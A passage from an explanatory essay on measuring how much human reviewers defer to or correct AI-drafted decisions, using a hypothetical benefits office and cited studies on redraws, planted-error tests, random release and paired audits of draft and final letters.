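and the pass-through is 0.60, the average of the two columns. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.69. Much of that uncertainty comes from the 40 claims that each count five times. Athey and colleagues recommend dropping cases where one result is very unlikely, because a few enormous weights could otherwise dominate the estimate.

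The count in step 4 must include the draft that the caseworker saw. If the office estimated the chance from the nine redraws alone, its weights would be too large on average, because underestimating the chance raises a weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Athey and colleagues give another way to avoid this bias. The office keeps redrawing until the decision the caseworker saw has come up a fixed number of times, say five. The number of redraws divided by five then equals the right weight on average.

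A simpler version needs only one redraw per claim and no weights. The two drafts would disagree on about 100 of the claims in the first column and 64 of those in the second, so the result would be about 0.62. This is slightly higher than 0.60 because this version includes more of the evenly split claims.

Bundling affects this estimate too. If refusing drafts cite more rules than granting ones, some of the 0.70 may come from the citations. To find out how much, the office could look at claims where both kinds of draft cite a rule. The estimate also includes anything the office does in response to a draft. If it sends refusals to senior staff, for example, a refusing draft changes who reviews the claim as well as what that person reads.

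### What the office must store

A new draft helps only if it comes from the same process as the original. The office therefore has to keep the model version, its settings and the full input, including the claimant's file, the instructions to the model and any notes the caseworker typed.

If the tool looks up similar past cases, the office must store those as well. A benefits office adds new decisions to its records every day, so a redraw a month later might rely on different past cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 65 refund and claim requests, each shown with three past cases. When they switched the recorded decisions in near-copies of the request from "deny" to "approve", approvals rose by 42 percentage points. The model's settings also matter. In a smaller test on 34 requests,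 letting the model reason before answering cut approvals from 54% to 25%.

A researcher who gets access to two-year-old claims may well find that nobody can generate new drafts for them with the same model, because it has been retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and requests to it then fail. OpenAI also stops accepting requests to a model through its standard service after a shutdown date. A forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes OpenAI's schedule, under which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026.

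Even a model that still exists may have changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, with eight runs each time. The researchers concluded that the model had changed without notice, though this is a single small case. An office might not see such a change in its logs, since some services return only a general model name. Redraws are safest when made on the same day as the original draft.

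Caseworkers can also undo the randomness by pressing a "regenerate" button until they get a draft they like. A caseworker who has already decided to refuse will end up with a draft that recommends refusal, and the draft will seem to have caused the decision. The office should store every draft and base its comparison on the first one, which the caseworker did not choose. Pass-through then measures the influence of the first draft, even if the caseworker later replaced it.

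Athey and colleagues suggest a test that can reveal many of these problems. Among claims where 80% of the redraws are refusals, about 80% of the drafts that caseworkers saw should also have been refusals. If 95% of them were, the redraws don't come from the same process as the originals. The model may have changed, or the office may have stored the last draft instead of the first.

### What a high pass-through means

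Pass-through measures deference more directly than counting unedited letters does, but only for claims on which the drafts disagree. These tend to be close calls, where either decision may be defensible and a caseworker who follows the draft may be acting sensibly. The same caseworker might immediately overrule a draft that refuses an obviously eligible claimant, so the pass-through of 0.70 can't safely be applied to the office's other claims.

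A claim that gets mixed answers from the model may still be clear to a person. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests on which DeepSeek had given mixed answers. By consensus, they approved 19, denied 20, and found that one lacked enough information for a decision. Which requests get mixed answers also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer all six times on 45 of the 65 requests on which DeepSeek's answers were mixed. An office should have people grade its mixed claims to see how many have a clear right answer, since deferring to a draft whose answer depended on chance is harder to defend on those claims.

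High pass-through also doesn't show that outcomes are worse. Suppose each of the 200 evenly split claims has one right decision, so that half of the drafts caseworkers see are wrong. In the 70% of claims where the decision follows the draft, half of the decisions are wrong, which makes 35% of all claims. Caseworkers decide the other 30% for themselves. If they are always right there, the final error rate is 35%, and if they are always wrong, it is 65%. With a pass-through of 0.70, review could therefore have lowered the error rate from the drafts' 50% by 15 percentage points or raised it by 15.

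The method also leaves out claims on which the AI makes the same mistake every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes tests in which language models repeatedly answered 30 questions about contracts. In one set of results, the answers to 24 questions were consistent, but three of those were wrong every time. In another, 25 were consistent and four of those were wrong every time. A benefits office's pass-through would be the same whether its caseworkers caught nearly all such errors or almost none.

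### When drafts rarely differ

Mixed claims may be hard to find. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests meant to be borderline under the policies of organizations such as Airbnb, Apple and the American tax agency, but DeepSeek gave mixed answers over four tries on only 65 of them. Ordinary claims are presumably more clear-cut. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly other AI systems had reported unfinished work, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. These were judgments rather than letters, but the decision in a drafted letter may be just as stable.

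If 2% of claims have mixed drafts, the office needs 20,000 claims to find the 400 in the example. At ten drafts per claim, that means labelling 200,000 drafts, and a coder that mislabels one in 1,000 would add about 200 claims that only look mixed. These would probably pull the estimated pass-through towards zero, because a caseworker who follows a mislabelled draft seems to have overruled it. A person should check the labels on every claim that appears to have mixed drafts.

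A low temperature makes variation rarer still. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. According to *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), some variation remains partly because cloud services send requests to different servers, which may round numbers slightly differently. The office can't solve the lack of variation by raising the temperature only for the redraws, because the redraws would no longer show which drafts caseworkers might have seen.

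Some designers deliberately remove all variation. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) presents a student-advising system that always makes the same recommendation for the same record. Its designers reasonably consider it a failure if a student can ask twice and get different advice. But if the benefits office bought a tool like that, redrawing would be useless because the recommendation for a given record would never change.

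### Changes of model or prompt

When an office replaces its model or rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), drafts may change even on claims where they never varied before. Athey and colleagues point out that a prompt change can serve as an instrument. In the benefits office, an instrument would change the draft and could affect the final decision only through the draft.

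Suppose the office switches to a new version on 1 June. It runs both versions on all the claims from May and June and keeps those that the old version refuses and the new one grants. In May, caseworkers saw the old version's refusals and refused 84% of these claims. In June, they saw the new version's grants and refused 30%. If nothing else changed, the pass-through is 0.54. The office can check this using claims on which both versions agree, because the switch shouldn't affect caseworkers' decisions on those. If the refusal rate on those claims fell by four points, something else probably changed, and difference-in-differences subtracts that fall to give 0.50.

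The office has to run both versions on each claim because it can't assume that a new model is consistently stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the models graded, but in different directions and by different amounts, even within one model family. If a new version refused some claims that the old one granted and granted others that the old one refused, the total number of refusals might hardly change. There may also be few differences between drafts to study. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that different models, settings and prompts gave similar results on questions of legal interpretation, and that models disagreed with each other much less than people did.

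A change of version may alter several features of a draft at once. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface in September 2026, while they were putting the same questions to its chatbot. The average score for presidential actions dropped from 3.20 to 2.50, and the average comment on them grew from 31 to 90 characters. If the benefits office's letters changed in the same way, the office could not easily tell whether caseworkers were responding to the new decisions or to the longer explanations.

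#### Other changes on the same day

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a model change that nobody in the study had chosen. On 12 June 2026, an American export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that developers accepted into a project within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

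The study estimates the effect of access to a model and does not measure how closely anyone followed its drafts, but the same difficulties would arise in the benefits office. Users who lost Fable 5 may also have had different speeds and usage limits, so the estimate may include the effects of those differences. Hua also studied five upgrades that developers chose for themselves, but these are weaker evidence because, as *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) explains, whatever leads a user to pick a model may also affect how the work turns out.

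According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic released one of the upgrades, Opus 4.7, on 16 April 2026 together with a new system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April after finding a 3% drop on one of its tests. Comparing the weeks before and after 16 April would therefore mix the effects of the new model and the instruction. Two earlier changes to Claude Code, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, had ended only days before the release.

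To measure pass-through, an office doesn't need to know whether the model or the prompt changed a draft, as long as its redraws use the model and prompt that were in use on each date. But the estimate will be wrong if something else affects caseworkers' decisions when the version changes. Caseworkers might attend a training session that day or get new guidance on eligibility. A faster tool could also leave them more time to read the file. Checking the claims on which both versions agree may reveal such changes, but it can miss any that mainly affect borderline claims.

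If the office controls the switch between versions, it can avoid most of these problems by running both for a few weeks and randomly choosing which one drafts each letter. Both groups of claims then pass through the same office on the same days, with the same staff and guidance. This also works with a tool that always produces the same draft for the same claim, as long as the two versions sometimes disagree.

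## Testing reviewers on drafts with known errors

Pass-through can't show whether caseworkers catch a mistake that the AI makes every time. A researcher can test this by planting a mistake. Suppose a draft correctly grants a claim, and the researcher changes the claimant's monthly income from $1,200 to $2,100 and the decision to a refusal. If a caseworker signs that letter unchanged, it can't be because they checked the file and rightly agreed with the draft. Unlike the accidental score errors in Allegheny County, planted errors let the researcher choose at random which drafts contain them.

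A missed error doesn't prove that the caseworker deferred to the draft. They may not have read the file, or might have misread the same payslip without a draft. To measure the draft's effect, the researcher can give the same file to other caseworkers with no draft. If 10% of them wrongly refuse the claim, compared with 60% of those who see the wrong draft, the draft raises the rate of wrong refusals by 50 percentage points.

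### Running the test

A planted-error test takes five steps.

1. Choose the errors. The best models are mistakes that graders have already found in the AI's own drafts, such as a misread payslip or an outdated rule.
2. Decide how common to make them. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the test needs thousands of drafts. If half do, caseworkers will soon realise that something is going on.
3. Hide them. The altered passage should read like the rest of the letter, and its figures should agree with each other. Otherwise a caseworker may notice the clumsy alteration without opening the file.
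4. Score the corrections, using a rule written beforehand. A caseworker who rewords the sentence around a wrong deadline hasn't fixed the deadline.
5. Count the false alarms, meaning correct drafts that a caseworker makes wrong. Graders have to check the unaltered drafts first, since the AI may have made mistakes of its own.

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers review 580 test drafts. Researchers planted a wrong decision in 120, and graders confirmed that the other 460 were right. The caseworkers correct 45 of the 120 (37.5%) and spoil 5 of the 460 (1.1%). That is 40 fewer errors in 580 drafts, a fall of almost seven percentage points, but the fall is this large only because the researchers planted so many errors. Of the office's real drafts, 8% are wrong, so

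review effect = −(0.08 × 0.375) + (0.92 × 0.011) = −2 points,

as in the original example. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to −0.9 points, and would be wider if some caseworkers were much more careful than others. More of the uncertainty comes from the sound drafts than from the planted errors, because sound drafts make up most of the office's work and the test found only five false alarms. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

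### Physicians with flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care physicians caught errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed replies to 18 messages, and four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. For each of these four, at least 13 physicians missed the problem. The average physician missed two thirds of the flawed replies, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

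The medical reference service epocrates reports that 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. In roughly another fifth to a third of the erroneous drafts, then, the physician made edits but left the error in.

Another trial compared sound and flawed advice on the same cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. A random half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one. The group with flawed advice also scored 14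 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, from graders who didn't know which set each physician had received.

The gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered accuracy on those by about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the advice may have been even larger. But every physician had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether those with the flawed set would have done better with no advice.

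Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly from AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a fictional AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Each suggestion was a single category, so radiologists could adopt it without reading any argument for it.

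### Errors the AI makes itself

Researchers with a reliable answer key can test reviewers on the AI's own mistakes instead of planting errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this with debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds, which leaves court staff to notice any defects in the claim. An assistant built on GPT-4.1 checked seven legal requirements in each case and cited the pages it relied on. The researchers gave a random subset of 66 law students access to the assistant, then compared all the students' answers with the majority view of three trained annotators.

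This is one of the few studies with all three comparisons. Averaged over the seven requirements, the published accuracy figures are about 88% for students alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI. The assistance effect is about five percentage points, and students with the AI were also 26% faster. The review effect is about one point, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically different from zero.

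The study also shows why it matters to count false alarms. One requirement concerned the date of the last payment and whether the plaintiff had sued in time. Each group completed 204 reviews, 32 of them of cases that failed this requirement. The published rates imply that unaided students missed three defects and wrongly flagged about 42 sound cases, while students with the AI missed one defect and wrongly flagged about 23 sound cases. Scoring only the defective cases would have captured the reduction of two missed defects but not the reduction of about 19 false alarms.

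The students were probably more careful than the court's attorneys. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the attorneys spend about four minutes. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although the annotators found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

#### Mistakes that people would make anyway

Counting how often reviewers agree with a wrong AI can greatly overstate how often they defer to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain talk to 260 simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations, which the researchers selected at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw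 it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), while doctors who didn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%).

Most of the agreement might have occurred without the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it is unclear whether the AI misled anyone. The overlap may be so large because the AI's only input was the doctor's conversation. If the doctor forgot to ask an important question, the answer was unavailable to both.

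Natural errors also make it hard to compare ways of presenting advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. Some radiologists worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, including any mistakes it contained. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if GPT-4 had listed five possibilities, but about 30% of the time if it had reasoned step by step or given a single answer.

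GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single answer and four when it reasoned step by step. Because the radiologists did not face the same errors in each format, the results don't establish that lists are dangerous. With planted errors, a researcher could present the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats. A researcher could also test whether citations cause the deference that Chanda and colleagues found by attaching a seemingly supportive citation to a random half of the planted errors.

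### How much checking is worthwhile

Caseworkers who miss most of the planted errors may look careless, but checking takes time, and at some point another minute isn't worth it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out where that point lies. In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

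1 − e^(−V/κ).

On this detection curve, if κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Repairing an error takes R minutes, while an error that remains in the released document takes up c minutes of somebody's time later.

Let r be the chance that the draft contains an error that the reviewer has not yet found. Another minute of checking finds it with a probability of roughly r ÷ κ, which saves c − R minutes. The minute is therefore worth spending until r falls to

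q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

If the AI's error rate is below q†, checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the drafts' true error rate would then behave as follows.

| Drafts that are wrong | Minutes of checking per draft | Errors found per 1,000 drafts | Errors sent per 1,000 drafts | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
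| 8% | 11.2 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 11% |
| 4% | 7.8 | 31.5 | 8.5 | 21% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

As the drafts improve from 8% wrong to 2% wrong over two upgrades, the reviewer spends less time on each, and the final error rate stays at 0.85%. Review is still catching errors, because without it the final rate would have fallen from 8% to 2%. But a manager who saw only the constant final rate might conclude that review was doing nothing. The share of errors that the reviewer misses also quadruples, so a reviewer who scores worse on a planted-error test could be responding sensibly to better drafts.

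The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve and on the reviewer reading the whole draft. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the rate of errors sent is only roughly flat, at 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are.

Under the model, a poor catch rate can also look reasonable. The benefits office's caseworkers miss 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000. With κ at five minutes, well-informed caseworkers would miss that many if they thought letting an error go out was only 100 minutes worse than repairing it. They would spend about 2.4 minutes on each draft. If an error costs a family a month's income, the caseworkers are checking too little, perhaps because someone else bears the cost.

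Reviewers may also misjudge how good the drafts are. In Lijo's example, if more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft. Once the time lost later to the extra errors is included, the total loss is 33.5 minutes. An office would need to check many drafts to establish that checking is no longer needed. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

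#### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI models, not people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs containing nine financial figures, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs and could look up the true figures in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and an error that reached the client counted as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

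When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either every figure or none. At error rates of 10% or more, it always checked every figure, and no errors got through. This hardly tests the prediction of a flat error rate, because that prediction assumes even a long check can miss something.

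The result on misplaced trust is clearer. Lijo planted errors in 30% of drafts but told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out wrong, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference, and seven of 40 still went out wrong. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. People may respond differently, since they aren't usually given a price for each mistake. But an office that repeats a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure to its staff should watch whether they check less.

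### Differences from ordinary work

Tests usually contain far more errors than real work does. Errors affected 22% of the drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, and half of the cases for physicians who received the flawed set in the Pakistani trial. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of AI-written clinical notes that found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. Those rates are per sentence, so the share of notes with at least one error would be higher. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, and a reviewer who has read 50 correct letters in a row may stop looking for errors. A test with many errors can therefore make review seem more effective than it is in real work.

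Simulated stakes could bias the result in either direction. A physician who knows that no patient will receive the reply may not bother to check a dose. But people who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and found the first set too easy to catch. Making harder ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the final 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Lijo had planned to compare planted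 with natural errors, but Claude Haiku made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

Omissions are hard to plant in a letter because the researcher must first decide what it should have contained. Deleting an appeal deadline that every letter must include creates a clear error, but deleting a sentence about reporting a new job may not if a competent caseworker could reasonably have left it out. Omissions are also harder for reviewers to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong. But a test without omissions would leave out the more common problem in the clinical notes.

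#### Planting errors in live cases

An office can make the test more realistic by planting errors in its everyday work, but then a missed error could cost a real claimant a month's rent. The usual safeguard is for the system to hold the letter after the caseworker signs it, so that someone who knows about the planted error can send a correct version. This person also has to check whatever else the caseworker changed. The office should decide in advance how long it can delay a letter, and exclude urgent claims.

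Besides holding back test letters, the office needs to keep them out of every connected system, because a planted error can spread even if the letter is never sent. A false income figure could remain in the claimant's file or trigger a payment change as soon as the caseworker signs. If the drafting tool looks up past decisions, it could also copy the error into another claimant's letter.

Caseworkers also have an interest in how the office uses the results. The office can tell them that some drafts will contain planted errors without identifying which ones, though the warning may make them more careful than usual. It is safer to plant the errors in altered copies of closed claims, with new names and dates, than in live claims. No claimant is waiting for a decision on the copies, but the office must still stop the letters from going out, and the test works only if caseworkers can't tell the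 copies from live claims.

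## Comparing reviewed and unreviewed drafts

A planted-error test shows how caseworkers handle mistakes that someone selected for the test. To estimate the effect of review on the AI's ordinary drafts, an office has to compare reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. Both groups start with an AI draft, so the office doesn't need staff who still write letters from scratch.

Researchers have rarely compared AI text that a person reviewed with similar text sent unreviewed. Most field trials keep a control group without AI, so they estimate the effect of AI assistance. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant. At the median district's level of access, the assistant and training in its use raised the number of resolved cases by an estimated 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*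 (2025) compares seven uses of AI at an online retailer with the retailer's practice without AI. One of the seven was tested on more than 13 million consumers. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a 17-day trial of human-supervised AI chats with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. In the control group, people handled every chat. None of these trials compared reviewed and unreviewed AI text.

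### Releasing a random share

The strongest design is to send some drafts without review and let chance decide which ones.

1. Choose claims for which an unreviewed letter is acceptable, such as those involving small sums and errors that are easy to reverse.
2. Let the tool write each draft, then randomly assign the claim to review or release before any caseworker opens it.
3. Have graders check the letters from both groups against the file, without knowing which group a letter came from. Count the phone calls, appeals and overpayments that follow.
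4. Compare the groups as chance formed them, even if a worried caseworker pulled a letter out of the release group.

The office also has to decide how many claims it needs. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 8% to 6%, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. If p₀ is the error rate without review and p₁ the rate with it, then

claims per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

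= 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,550.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall of one percentage point, from 8% to 7%, would take more than four times as many claims.

If the office released 2,550 letters without review, it would send about 51 more wrong letters than if it had reviewed them all. It can reduce that number by reviewing more drafts for the comparison. If it releases one draft in ten without review, it needs about 1,570 unreviewed letters and 14,100 reviewed ones, and sends about 31 extra wrong letters.

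The result applies only to the kind of claim the office was willing to release without review. An office might release only drafts that grant small sums, so that a mistake would cost it money but wouldn't deprive a family of its income. It would then learn nothing about how often review prevents a wrongful refusal.

Releasing some drafts unreviewed can also change how people review the rest. If caseworkers no longer see one letter in ten, they have about 11% more time for each of the others, which may make review look better than it normally is. Someone could also interfere with the assignment of drafts to groups, which is a more basic problem. The office can check for this by grading the stored drafts from both groups, which should have about the same error rate before review.

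#### When release isn't an option

Many of the most consequential AI drafts can't be issued without human review. In Nevada, referees have to sign the rulings that the state's tool drafts. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts an award that a human arbitrator must revise as needed and issue. In a British pilot, an AI tool summarised asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool as a way to speed up their work. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The check was sensible, but because of it the pilot can't show how many of those errors the officials would have caught. Even after the check, 23% of users were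 not fully confident in the summaries.

Reviewing letters after they go out is a compromise. Utah is trying this approach with prescription renewals handled by an AI from the company Doctronic. According to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them, then check every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. A benefits office could randomly assign letters to be reviewed before or after sending, and correct any mistakes within a few days. The comparison would measure only the harm that errors do before the office corrects them.

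Utah's phases are not randomized, so anything else that changes between them could affect a comparison. The groups are also small. If their error rates were like those in the benefits office, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These figures all come from the phase with full review, and the physicians may sometimes have agreed because they deferred to the AI.

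### Auditing two versions of the same letter

An office that can't release any drafts can grade the draft and the final version of the same letter.

1. Take a random sample of claims and retrieve the first draft and the letter that went out.
2. Remove names, dates of editing and tracked changes, and put the two versions in random order.
3. Have graders check each version against the file, using a rule written beforehand.
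4. Count the drafts that review corrected and the ones it spoiled.

In the invented office, review corrects 30 drafts in every 1,000 and spoils 10, so the review effect is 1% − 3% = −2 points. If b is the share corrected and s the share spoiled, the number of claims needed for the same 80% chance of detection is

claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(b + s) − (b − s)²] ÷ (b − s)²

= 7.84 × (0.04 − 0.0004) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 780.

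Random release with two equal groups would need 5,100. The audit needs fewer because it compares each claim with itself, so it doesn't matter if some claims are harder than others.

The graders may have even fewer letters to judge. If only the decision counts, a letter that keeps the draft's decision is right in both versions or wrong in both, so it doesn't affect the difference between reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Caseworkers change the decision on about 31 of the 780 claims, and the graders have to judge only those. They should also get some letters with unchanged decisions, so that they can't assume every file contains an override.

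Grading mistakes usually make review look less effective. If graders choose the wrong version in one override out of ten, they will count 28 corrections and 12 spoiled drafts per 1,000, and the estimated effect will shrink to −1.6 points. Graders may also favour the version a person wrote if they can tell which it is. The office can check by asking them to guess after each pair. If they are usually right, their grades may be biased.

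Recording how serious each error is is also useful, because thirty corrected typing errors would not make up for ten families wrongly refused. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

What graders look for also depends on how people use the tool. *How do judges use large language models?* (2024) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge decides the case first, the AI writes the reasoning, and the judge then revises it. The AI's draft follows the judge's decision, so an audit that compared only decisions would probably find almost no effect, and the graders would have to assess the reasoning.

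#### Unemployment claims in Colorado

The closest field evidence comes from *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), in which Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on a tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers when it is unclear why someone left a job. Eight of the department's adjudicators wrote questionnaires for 200 old claims, using the tool in some weeks but not others. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing where they came from.

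| Comparison | What it measures | Result | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI and AI alone | Close to the review effect | Strong preference for adjudicator with AI | 202 |
| Adjudicator with AI and adjudicator alone | Assistance effect | No clear difference | 750 |
| AI alone and the questionnaire originally sent | Neither effect | AI preferred in 54%, original in 31% | 90 |
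| Adjudicator alone and the questionnaire originally sent | Effect of the trial's conditions and choice of staff | Adjudicator preferred in 56%, original in 26% | 105 |

Adjudicators sent 22% of the AI's drafts unedited and replaced only 1% entirely. Their review clearly improved the drafts, but the resulting questionnaires were no better than those adjudicators wrote alone, and the tool saved an average of four seconds. If the study had measured only whether the AI helped adjudicators, the department could have concluded that no stage of the process was useful.

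The adjudicators' contribution may have gone beyond editing, since they also chose topics for the questions and could type instructions before the AI wrote anything. The trial measured which questionnaire the reviewers preferred, not errors, and nobody received the questionnaires, so it can't show whether better questions lead to better decisions.

The last two rows of the table show how old letters can mislead when used as a baseline. The AI's drafts beat the questionnaires the department had originally sent, but so did the questionnaires adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog, or took more care because they were in a study. An adjudicator with 40 claims waiting might improve a draft less than those in the trial did.

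#### When editing makes drafts worse

A medical study had the opposite result. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians edited the drafts, and other physicians, who were given the correct diagnosis, rated both versions. The published percentages imply that editing improved the quality of the diagnosis in four scenarios, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in 43. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20.

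The same reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60 scenarios when a less experienced physician had written the draft, although they didn't know who had written each draft. The AI's unedited notes scored higher than the clinicians' notes, so reviewers had less to correct and could more easily make the notes worse. Colorado's tool was a small model that had to run on the state's own secure system. The two results are consistent with the idea that the effect of review depends heavily on draft quality, though the tasks also differed.

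Reviewers have the most to fix when drafts are very poor. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction would be a bad guide to how much review improves a current language model's drafts.

An office can't replace the audit by comparing the drafts reviewers used with the drafts they discarded. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those Stanford's clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't. The clinicians seem to have chosen the better drafts, but the numbers don't show whether they corrected the errors in them. Some subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

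#### What an audit misses

Graders can't tell how a claimant would have responded to the unsent draft. To measure outcomes that depend on the claimant's behaviour, the office needs to choose at random whether to send the reviewed or the unreviewed draft.

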